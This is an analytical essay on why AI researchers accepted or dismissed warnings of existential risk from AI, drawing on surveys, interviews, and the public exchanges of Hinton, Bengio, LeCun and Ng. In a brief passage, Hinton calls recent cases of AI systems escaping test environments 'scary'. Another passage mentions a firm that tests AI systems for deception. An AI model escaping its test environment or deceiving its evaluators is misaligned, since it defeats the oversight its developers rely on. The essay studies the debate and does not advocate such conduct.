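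Hobbhahn suggested three reasons. Senior academics owe most of their status to their current field, so they have a strong motive to carry on with it. They also had clearly more power and experience than he did. Finally, they had worked with machine learning for many years and had repeatedly seen AI fall short of its promoters' promises. Only the first reason is a career motive. A professor may dismiss a student simply because he is a student, and one who has lived through several waves of hype has relevant experience to draw on. Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued, and he asked readers not to treat this as strong evidence.

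Hobbhahn had much more experience with doctoral students, and he saw clear career pressure among them. They needed publications and citations to stay in academia. They knew that safety was not an established academic field and that other academics might not take them seriously if they joined it. Many asked how they could contribute, but they were often more interested in making their existing topic sound like safety than in switching topics. He found this understandable and admitted he had done it himself. Even people who agreed that the problem was very serious rarely changed what they did.

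Gates found a similar gap after the 97 interviews. Five or six months later, 82 of the 86 researchers Gates contacted replied to a follow-up. Of these, 42 said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 had done anything new at work because of it. When asked during the interviews about working on alignment, 35 people said they would not, 13 were interested but had reservations, and three already worked on it. Gates came to think that many had understood the question as being about whether they were free to take on a project close to their existing research and skills.

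Career pressure therefore seems to explain what researchers work on much better than what they believe. This counts against the view that researchers deny the danger to protect their careers. If researchers can call the problem serious and go on working as before, they have little career reason to deny it.

Other data show no clear effect of seniority on belief. In Gates's interviews age hardly mattered, and people who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger than those who accepted them. But *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, which breaks down AI Impacts' 2022 results, gives Hobbhahn some support. Gates summarizes it as finding that early-career researchers seemed more concerned, though the size of the difference varied by question.

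If eminent researchers protected themselves by placing AGI in the far future, they would give later dates than other researchers. But Gates found a weak tendency for researchers with a higher h-index to expect AGI sooner. In AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey, neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on when people expected machines to outperform humans at every task (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

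The career explanation is also hard to test because it can predict either more or less resistance from professors than from students. A professor has more invested in a method, but one with a permanent post can change subject without losing a salary.

### Universities and companies

The money explanation is easier to test, at least roughly. People who work for AI companies usually earn more from AI than academics do, and many own shares that could lose value if AI were restricted. If money explains the resistance, they should be more eager than academics to believe that the danger is small.

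| Survey | Measure | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 10% | 12.75% |
| Field | "We can always turn off AIs", mean from 1 to 5 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Hype is the greatest worry | 4% | 7% |

Company researchers are slightly more hopeful than academics and more annoyed by hype, but they give the same median chance of extinction. Karanam reports that 3% of UCL's respondents worried most about existential risk, and that this share was similar in both groups. Gates found no large difference in sympathy for the arguments, while in AI Impacts' 2022 data people in industry were more worried than academics. Field's industry participants were less likely than academics to trust the off switch but more likely to call catastrophic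 risks overstated, though there were too few of them to support a conclusion.

UCL's survey also asked whether AI companies should be free to train their models on any public text and images. A quarter of all respondents agreed. In universities, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the original creators, and almost as many in industry (43%) did. That rule would be expensive for many AI companies, so industry researchers had a reason to oppose it.

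One of UCL's results does fit the money explanation. Company researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much, and public worry leads to regulation and lost customers. They might hold this view out of self-interest, or because they deal more often with customers who have strange ideas about AI.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that the people closest to the most advanced systems were less sceptical than academics about at least one part of the warnings, that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, of whom seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks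 from AI.

That is the reverse of what we would expect if money alone explained the resistance, but the sample has problems. The team invited 182 people, and 10 of the 25 who took part came through personal recommendations or contacts from a safety training programme. Company researchers may also like the idea of explosive growth because it would make their work extraordinarily important. Their reasons for accepting that part of the warnings could be as self-serving as any academic's reasons for rejecting it.

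Some senior people in the industry now take the subject seriously in public, whatever they might stand to lose. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Horvitz had set up the 2009 panel that doubted such an explosion would happen.

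All these comparisons use a researcher's employer as a crude measure of financial interest. Many academics depend on company grants or hope for company jobs, and some work at both a university and a company. Worried researchers may have left the companies, or may have joined them to work on safety. It would be better to ask researchers what share of their wealth depends on AI and compare the answers with their views, but none of these surveys reports doing so.

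### Three winners of one prize

Self-image is the hardest of the three to measure, and none of the surveys measured it. The best-known natural test is the disagreement among Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilisation, but LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at less than 1%, in a post that Field cites.

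Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all had reason to be proud of deep learning, so it would be painful for any of them to conclude that it could prove disastrous. If self-image decided their views, the three would probably agree, but Hinton and Bengio accepted that conclusion and LeCun did not. Employment explains the disagreement a little better, because LeCun was working for Meta in 2023, while Bengio, according to Time, had never been tempted by the higher pay in industry. But Hinton worked at Google and left to warn about the risks. His salary evidently did not prevent him from becoming worried, though he may have found it easier to speak after he left.

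Three famous men show that someone can have an enormous personal stake in AI and still come to fear it, but we can't infer from their cases how self-image affects ordinary researchers.

In UCL's survey, nearly a quarter of the answers about researchers' greatest worry mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that people who frame the problem this way treat the technology and its creators as neutral and blame the users. This hints that self-image may play a part, since the framing would comfort a researcher who wanted to feel good about building AI. However, two thirds of the same respondents agreed that the creators should be responsible for what their systems do in the world, which would be odd if they mainly wanted to avoid blame.

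### Explanations that need no hidden motive

Researchers may reject the warnings because they remember earlier promises about AI. Krueger argues in *Facing AI extinction* that by 2012 several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in reproducing human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, he writes, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant. One participant in Field's survey read a passage that predicted huge gains within a few years and compared it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts based on the number of transistors on a chip.

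This explanation fits Hobbhahn's professors as well as the career motive does. The two should become easier to tell apart over time, because memories of failure should matter less as AI succeeds, while the financial reasons for denial grow with the industry. Hobbhahn wrote in 2022 that his conversations had become much easier over about three years. He thought one reason was that people could now picture the danger, but he also considered that he might have become better at explaining it.

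Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, as in 2016. Researchers evidently changed their minds about how fast AI was improving without becoming more worried about where it would lead. An impartial person might well have answered the same way, since a machine that arrives 13 years earlier isn't necessarily more dangerous, so the surveys don't show whether researchers were accepting flattering news and rejecting unwelcome news.

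Many researchers also distrust arguments that come without data. As Krueger notes, no safe experiment can show definitively whether an AI system would kill everyone. Field cites the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from the faults of existing systems, from a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. People trained in the engineering approach may regard the philosophical one as unscientific whatever it concludes. One of Field's participants complained that a reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization". Another complained that it extended a trend from a few data points, which "anyone with a scientific brain" knows not to do.

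Bengio accepts that researchers cannot settle this question with the controlled experiments they are used to. He thinks people also mean different things by caution, and gives the example of two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and considered it conservative to play the possibility down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative choice was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Fermi's rule was a good one for making scientific claims and Szilard's was a good one for making decisions, so two AI researchers could disagree in the same way without either having a selfish motive.

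Field's preferred explanation, unfamiliarity, has some further support. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues say this may only mean that worried people think about the subject more. They also report that 71% of those who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. That figure is probably a mistake, because they report a median of 5% for the same group and outcome.

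Among Gates's interviewees, more senior researchers were somewhat more likely to have heard of AI safety and alignment. If senior researchers really are more dismissive, as Hobbhahn's account of professors suggests, unfamiliarity with the subject is probably not the reason.

### The people who warn have motives too

O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in a technology they assess. That advice applies to the companies and also to people whose living depends on AI being dangerous. Hobbhahn later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Bengio now also works at LawZero, an organisation he founded to develop safer AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much AI safety work, funded AI Impacts' 2023 survey. O'Donovan's team at UCL also has a stake, since it belongs to a centre for responsible innovation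 and its paper ends by calling for more public dialogue about innovation.

People who give warnings also have careers, money and self-image at stake. A safety researcher who stopped believing in the danger might have to abandon a career. An organisation that announced that the risk was negligible would have trouble raising money to study it. The belief that one is helping to save humanity is very flattering, and someone who holds it may accept weak evidence of danger too readily, or look for faults only in reassuring results. Famous researchers who give warnings also attract attention, which they may enjoy.

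The incentives have not always been equally strong on both sides. The students who told Hobbhahn that safety was a career risk were describing a time when academics who took the warnings seriously had more to lose than to gain. People who joined the safety field then are harder to accuse of following the money. But a belief that once put someone's career at risk can become profitable later, and after years of work they may find it just as hard to give up.

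### What a motive can show

If someone proved that a sceptic dismissed the warnings to protect his shares, we would know his motive, but the danger would be no larger or smaller. Similarly, Papert was angry at Dreyfus in the 1960s, but he was right that some of Dreyfus's facts were wrong.

A motive does matter when people have to take someone's word for something, and simple arithmetic shows how much. The numbers here are invented. Say that you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and you ask an expert who, if it is real, will dismiss it only 20% of the time, but who will dismiss it 90% of the time if it isn't. The expert dismisses it. The chance that the danger is real is now

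(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%.

You then learn that this expert's salary depends on the answer, and that he would have dismissed the danger 90% of the time whether or not it was real. His denial is therefore not evidence for or against the danger, so you go back to 10% but not above it.

The same calculation works for a warning. Suppose the first, honest expert had warned you, which by these numbers happens 80% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. Your estimate would have risen to about 47%. If you then learned that the person would have warned you regardless, your estimate would again return to 10%. People who expose the other side's motives often write as if they had shown that their own side was right, when at most they have shown that one person's opinion shouldn't count as evidence.

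When an expert gives an argument instead of a bare opinion, other people can check it without knowing anything about the expert's finances or feelings. Bengio was calm in 2019 partly because he thought human-level AI was far away, and later systems gave him grounds to revise that view whether or not he had wanted it to be true. Motives can still distort the evidence by influencing which experiments people run and which results they publish. People with different stakes can correct for this by testing the same systems and sharing their data with one another.

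## Does it matter how a warning is worded and who gives it?

Researchers usually notice an argument's author and tone before they assess the argument itself. A few small studies and first-hand accounts suggest that wording affects how much AI researchers like a warning, and that an eminent colleague can get them to listen to one. There is much less evidence that the wording or the messenger changes what they believe.

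### Eight introductions to AI safety

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) randomly selected about 28 machine learning researchers from authors at three leading conferences in 2021 and gave them all the same eight introductions to AI safety to read or watch. The researchers rated each piece from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Gates and Burns combined the ratings into one ranking. The table's last column shows when people came to each piece in the seven-stage programme.

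| Rank | Piece | Purpose in the programme | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | Styles of thinking about future AI | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | What machine learning researchers think | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Short overview | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Common misconceptions | 7 |
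| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Short overview | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | Directions for research | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | How models could become misaligned | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | In-depth argument that the risk is serious | 3 |

Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher whose posts compare how engineers and philosophers think about future systems. Carlsmith is a philosopher whose talk argues directly that AI poses an existential risk. In written comments, participants repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They asked for realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation.

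Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material written for them by other machine learning researchers. They also noticed that the three lowest-ranked pieces were popular among effective altruists, who have supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. People who choose reading for sceptical colleagues may therefore be picking the pieces that they themselves found convincing.

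Participants saw the authors' names, so the study cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the author. Christiano's low rank doesn't fit the conclusion well, since he had done machine learning research himself and was describing technical work. Gates, who was running the study, gave the second-ranked talk, and participants may have been polite about it.

Everyone also went through the pieces in the same order. The three lowest-ranked pieces came in a row in the middle of the programme, starting with Carlsmith's talk. Readers may have been harder on Cotra and Christiano because Carlsmith had annoyed them, or because they were tired. The whole programme took about three and a half hours, and few researchers with no interest in the subject would be willing to give it that much time.

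The differences near the top of the ranking are small. On the question of how much people liked each piece, Steinhardt's average was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4. Each average had a standard error of 0.2, a measure of how much it would typically vary if someone repeated the study with different people. A reader of the study compared the two averages by dividing the gap by its own standard error:

*t* = (5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3 / 0.283 ≈ 1.06.

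Each piece received 29 ratings. If researchers in general liked the two pieces equally, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 29% of such studies (*p* ≈ 0.29), so it could easily be due to chance.

The calculation treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, although the same people rated both pieces. Some people may give everything high marks, and comparing each person's two ratings would remove that noise. If the correlation between the two ratings were 0.5, the standard error of the gap would fall to 0.2 and the *p*-value to about 14%. The correlation would have to be above roughly 0.7 for the gap to pass the usual 5% threshold. The difference between Steinhardt and Carlsmith is more likely to be real, because their pieces ranked at opposite ends on all three questions.

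### A randomised test

Gates and Burns did not measure whether any of the pieces changed people's beliefs. Field did, by having his experts rate his nine statements both before and after they read one of four randomly assigned texts:

- an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*
- an excerpt from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that concentrates on other technologies
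- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a dramatic near future
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as a baseline.

After the reading, people were slightly more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and slightly less likely to call those risks overstated. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, and the dramatic scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article.

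By a rough calculation, an experiment with about 22 readers per text has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if the true difference is at least about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Before the reading, answers to the statement that researchers should be concerned had a standard deviation of 1.13 points. If answers before and after the reading have a correlation of 0.8, the changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the difference between two groups' average changes would have a standard error of 0.71 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.21. An 80% chance of detection requires a true difference about 2.8 times the standard error.

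Academics and safety researchers differed by only 0.76 points on that statement. For the experiment to detect a difference between two passages, one of them, read in under five minutes, would have had to shift opinion by most of that gap relative to the other. On the same assumptions, the three warnings combined would have needed to shift opinion by about a quarter of a point. Field's experiment is therefore decent evidence that a short text does not transform researchers' views, but it cannot show that all texts work equally well.

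Two other features of the experiment may have hidden an effect. More than three quarters of the participants already agreed that researchers should be concerned, which left limited room for agreement to increase. Also, 24 of the 111 people dropped out before the final third of the survey. If some of them stopped because the text irritated them, the results left out people who could have shown a backlash.

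Participants also rated how plausible and convincing their text was, and Russell's scored highest. Field suggests that experts' arguments were better received than alarming scenarios or journalism, though again the differences were not statistically significant. In Gates and Burns's study, Russell had come only fifth of eight, against several younger machine learning researchers instead of Joy and Aschenbrenner. That fits Krueger's recollection that many younger researchers thought of Russell as old-school.

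One participant, asked what was wrong with the reading, complained that the United States was copying Europe's "incredibly stupid behavior" by restricting AI while its enemies caught up. Field had not asked about restricting AI, so this participant evidently connected the reading with a threat of regulation.

### What to say first

Hobbhahn, the doctoral student who talked to 100 to 200 academics, came to avoid mentioning extinction unless somebody asked about it. When he opened with it, people were less likely to take him seriously. Some thought he wanted attention. Others suspected a "Pascal's mugging", an attempt to make them act on a tiny probability by claiming that the possible harm is enormous.

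Hobbhahn thought this was a reasonable reaction. He would be sceptical himself if someone told him that nuclear power plants or overuse of fertiliser would end civilisation, because he could not think of a detailed way for it to happen. An academic who has never heard how AI might cause extinction is in the same position.

Starting with a technical problem worked better. Hobbhahn would say, for example, that nobody can see how a large model reaches its answers, or that models may fail in situations unlike their training data. He also asked people to consider how good GPT-3 was and how fast language models were improving, then to imagine a similar system in ten years that nobody understood or could control. This pitch usually convinced them that somebody should work on the problem.

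The pitch still includes the warnings' central concern, that people could lose control of a powerful system. Hobbhahn left out only the final step, from loss of control to extinction, and let his listeners ask about it. By contrast, when Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they politely changed the subject.

Hobbhahn also learned that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers tended to ignore blog posts but would take a paper seriously, even before peer review. He had better conversations when he stopped trying to convince people and explained why some researchers were worried. He thought that being the target of persuasion can feel like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. Trying to convince people had also made him less willing to consider objections, because he was treating his own view as settled.

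These are one person's impressions, mostly of young researchers in Germany before ChatGPT. Hobbhahn did not assign openings at random, and during the same years his delivery improved, he became more senior, and AI itself advanced. He found that detailed arguments like Cotra's about deep learning usually worked well, but Gates and Burns's participants ranked Cotra's essay second from last. Such arguments may work better in conversation, where people can interrupt with questions, or one of the two samples may be misleading.

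The best opening argument may also depend on an academic's politics. A teacher who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members commented on Hobbhahn's post that left-leaning colleagues responded more to bias and unemployment, and libertarians more to censorship and military misuse. The teacher found that conservatives were often receptive to arguments about extinction, and thought this was because they see civilisation as fragile. Many of these colleagues may not have worked on AI, but their reactions suggest that opening with extinction sometimes works.

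### An hour of conversation

Gates's 97 interviews were the most intensive attempt to present the warnings to ordinary researchers. About half of those who answered the follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

That is a much better result than Field's, and ChatGPT's release cannot explain it, because the follow-up took place earlier. But there was no comparison group, and people were telling the project that had tried to change their minds whether it had succeeded, which encourages them to overstate the effect. A lasting effect also need not mean greater concern, since someone could have come away with a clearer idea of why the arguments fail.

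During the interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41%) said they had. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. Even so, nearly everyone Gates later contacted replied, which would be surprising if many had felt attacked.

The interviews and the short readings differed in length, and only in the interviews could people raise objections and get an answer. If the chance to argue back made the difference, it matters more than the choice of words. Researchers who considered working on alignment mostly told Gates that they would need to learn more, or needed a specific research question or some incentive, none of which better phrasing would supply.

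### The case for respected insiders

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) gave the main theoretical argument for paying attention to who gives a warning and how it is framed. Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, distinguished extrinsic measures, which impose rules or incentives on researchers, from intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to build beneficial AI. He thought people had concentrated on extrinsic measures and neglected how researchers would react to them.

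A rule can succeed with little enforcement if people accept its purpose. Baum's example is the law requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs, which most obey even though the authorities rarely enforce it. A rule can also backfire. Some people believe a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning, because it would turn the act into a protest against censorship. Similarly, a regulation that AI researchers took as an insult could make them less careful about safety.

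Baum therefore recommended using messengers whom researchers respect and presenting beneficial AI as attractive. He warned against describing researchers as unwilling to pursue beneficial designs. Someone who starts by accusing colleagues of recklessness gives them a reason to defend themselves before they have heard the argument.

The advice is plausible, but Baum was arguing by analogy with environmental protection and other fields, because there was little research on promoting beneficial AI. He also listed stigma among the intrinsic measures, and stigma is hard to combine with a friendly message. If safety researchers stigmatize careless AI work, colleagues who do that work will correctly take the message to be that they are doing something wrong.

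### Hinton leaves Google

Six years later, a warning came from one of the most respected insiders in AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after more than a decade there, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. (Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 was similar.) Hinton said part of him regretted his life's work, and Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

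Expressing regret is a risky way to warn people, because it suggests that those who continue the same work should regret it too. But Hinton blamed himself before anyone else and said Google had acted responsibly, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* in Andrew Ng's newsletter, The Batch. He was also hard to dismiss as ignorant of neural networks or hostile to them.

Some people did listen to Hinton differently. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of Hinton's approach to AI, sent him a note of appreciation. Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that they still differed on technical matters but now agreed that there were serious risks in both the short and the long term. About a month later, however, Marcus said he was not personally that concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human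 extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

The other two winners of the 2018 Turing Award did not fully agree with Hinton when he resigned, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. By the end of the month Bengio, one of the two, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In an essay, he attributed his change of mind mainly to the abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hinton, too, had been surprised by how quickly the models improved. Going by their own accounts, the technology persuaded both men, rather than a well-worded warning.

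### One sentence and 350 signatures

The statement of May 30, 2023 asked for less than an open letter from that March, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed the letter, but Hinton had not. The May statement said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It included no call for a pause, no probability and no account of how the disaster would happen. Hinton signed it, along with Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

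Such a short text is easier to agree on because people can sign it for different reasons. Its vagueness also lets others read into it claims it does not make. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) told its audience that experts thought it was time to impose limits on AI. Many signatories did think so, but the statement they signed did not call for limits, and a researcher who learned of it from the news would have taken it as a demand for regulation.

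The signatures made it harder to misread what eminent researchers believed. That spring, LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton gave any significant probability to AI killing everyone. Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the March letter and that Hinton had called such an outcome "not inconceivable". Both men then signed the one-sentence statement about extinction in May.

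But the same list of names put other people off. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, responded that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from their own practices, such as data theft. Goudarzi asked why companies would keep improving a technology that worried their own leaders so much. Researchers can take an executive's signature either as a sign that the concern is not hostile to AI or as a sign that it is insincere.

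LeCun did not sign. In June, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" and considered it a projection of human nature onto machines. He had worked alongside Hinton and Bengio for decades, so he is unlikely to have rejected their warning because he didn't respect them. Three years later he still thought fears of extinction were wrong, and also called them "extremely destructive" because they were depressing some high school students, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

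Ng's response is more informative because he described how his opinion developed. About a week after the statement, he published a letter to his readers titled *Existential Risk?*. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but that his high regard for some of the scientists who had signed the statement gave him "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind". He promised to consult people who might explain the danger and to report back.

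One of the people Ng talked to was Hinton. According to Analytics India Magazine, the two agreed that AI researchers should try to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had. Ng gave Hinton's argument a hearing that he might not have given a stranger's, which is the effect a respected messenger is supposed to have.

In October Ng reported his conclusion in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. People had told him that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that AI might drive humans extinct without meaning to, as humans have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to saying that such things could happen. He said he could not prove that AI would spare humanity, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth would not bring hostile aliens.

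By then Ng also thought the warnings were doing harm. High school students had told an education company backed by his fund that they were uneasy about AI because it might lead to extinction, and he feared that the field would lose them. He accepted that many worried people were sincere, but said that others had a financial incentive to spread fear, such as speaking fees, money for nonprofit organisations or campaign contributions. Within five months he had gone from being curious about the views of colleagues he admired to defending the field against a threat to its recruitment and its freedom from regulation.

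Hinton and Ng still disagreed in 2026, when they appeared with the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li at a conference in Las Vegas. Hinton described recent cases of AI systems escaping from test environments as "scary". R&D World reports that Ng and Li acknowledged the cybersecurity risks but were more concerned about extreme rhetoric. Hinton was by then a Nobel laureate and could point to real incidents, but he had not persuaded Ng.

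Three prominent men may not be representative of their field. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in autumn 2023, after Hinton's resignation and the statement. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same as in 2022, though the team recruited more widely in 2023. If warnings from the field's most eminent figures had greatly changed private opinion, the survey should have shown it.

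### Approval and persuasion

Another reader of Gates and Burns's study noticed that the pieces researchers liked better tended to be less forceful about extinction, while the two most direct ones, by Cotra and Carlsmith, were unpopular. If so, the ratings may mainly reflect how little researchers had to accept to agree with each piece.

Suppose researchers read a text arguing that future AI systems may fail in surprising ways, which they already believe, and rate their agreement at 6 out of 7. A second text argues that AI could permanently disempower humanity, and raises their agreement with that idea from 2 to 3. The first text would score much higher on Gates and Burns's scale, although only the second changed anyone's opinion. Gates and Burns's participants found Cotra's essay about as informative as Russell's and Schulman's, but liked it less and agreed with it less. An unpopular text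 can still teach people something, but it can also make them more hostile, and nobody can tell which happened without measuring their beliefs before and after reading.

The same reader worried that gentle introductions would draw researchers into work with little bearing on extinction. Hobbhahn had seen something similar in the students who wanted to describe their existing topics as safety. If a speaker says only that models are hard to interpret, a colleague may agree, study interpretability, and never conclude that advanced AI could be dangerous. That would be close to a failure for a speaker who wants the colleague to reconsider building ever more powerful systems, though a success for one who mainly wants more interpretability research.

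Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 members of the public and found that those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. AI researchers may react differently from the public. People who campaign to protect jobs from AI may support policies that do nothing to keep advanced systems under control.

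*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* gives the opposite advice to Hobbhahn's. It recommends that speakers state the danger plainly and mention that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and highly cited researchers share the concern. Its author thinks listeners notice embarrassment, so speakers who act as if the belief in extinction were shameful teach others to see it that way. This advice also comes from personal experience, and is meant particularly for people who work on AI policy. When Krueger stated the danger plainly around 2016, people were indifferent, but he could not yet cite Hinton as sharing his concern. The two approaches are partly compatible, since a speaker can begin with a technical problem and still answer without embarrassment when asked how bad it could get.

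Sceptics have most consistently asked for an explanation of how AI would cause the harm. Marcus wanted concrete scenarios, Ng wanted specific arguments, and Hobbhahn's listeners could not see how AI would lead to extinction. Rewording a warning or adding a more famous signatory doesn't provide that explanation. Even providing one isn't always enough, since Cotra tried to do so in an essay that researchers disliked.

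A third reader objected that the study seemed to assume the arguments were correct and only needed better presentation, and was suspicious of how little intellectual credit machine learning researchers received. Gates replied that the interviews had already explored researchers' reasons. The objection still applies to any search for the most persuasive wording, because an appealing enough text could convince people of something false. Hobbhahn tries to explain the arguments instead of convincing people, which reduces this danger because a colleague who understands an argument and rejects it no longer counts as a failure.

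## How did safety researchers set their work apart from opposition to AI?

While Hobbhahn and Gates tried to win over colleagues in conversation, other safety researchers tried to show the whole field that they wanted AI to succeed. In 2015 they wrote a letter that almost any AI researcher could sign. The next year some of them restated their worries as technical problems that a student could work on. Until 2023 most of them avoided asking anyone to slow down. This approach helped make safety a respectable subject, but it also let people join the subject without considering whether AI could cause extinction. Some who fear extinction think this harm outweighed the benefit.

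### A letter that almost anyone could sign

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 AI researchers, executives and specialists in economics, law and ethics to a hotel in Puerto Rico. It kept journalists away so that participants could speak freely. Conn (2015) recalled in the institute's review of the year, *2015*, that few AI researchers had thought about safety before the meeting, but that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter".

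The 2015 open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* began by praising the field's progress and suggested that AI might help to end disease and poverty. It recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and presented this work as an expansion of AI research. Its most negative phrase was "potential pitfalls", and it did not mention extinction or call for a slowdown or regulation. The organisers covered superintelligence in a longer attached document, along with law, economics and computer security.

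A researcher could therefore sign the letter without believing that AI might ever escape control. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. The Future of Life Institute lists Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, the founders of DeepMind and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia among them. It also lists Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the most pessimistic people in the debate. Dietterich signed as president of AAAI, which printed the letter in its magazine.

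Etzioni signed too, but published his reassuring poll the following year. When Musk later warned American state governors about AI, Etzioni said in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* that Musk's obsession with an existential threat was "a distraction" from concerns about jobs and weapons. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the field's leaders did not consider safety research an attack on AI, which is how Russell and Tegmark used them against ITIF, but poor evidence that those leaders feared a disaster.

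Musk gave $10 million to fund the research the letter recommended. Nearly 300 groups applied, and in July the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. That was a lot for a small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of its main organisations, at about $1 million each. The grants also made it less risky for professors' careers to take an interest in safety, because they could win one without leaving computer science. Dietterich was among the recipients. Eight years later he refused to fill in AI Impacts' survey because he thought it sided with the doomers, so the letter and the grants had evidently attracted someone who was put off by talk of extinction.

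### What the newspapers made of it

The organisers had much less success with the press. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave mankind. The BBC headlined its report *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, although the experts had asked for more research. Some coverage was sober, such as *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015).

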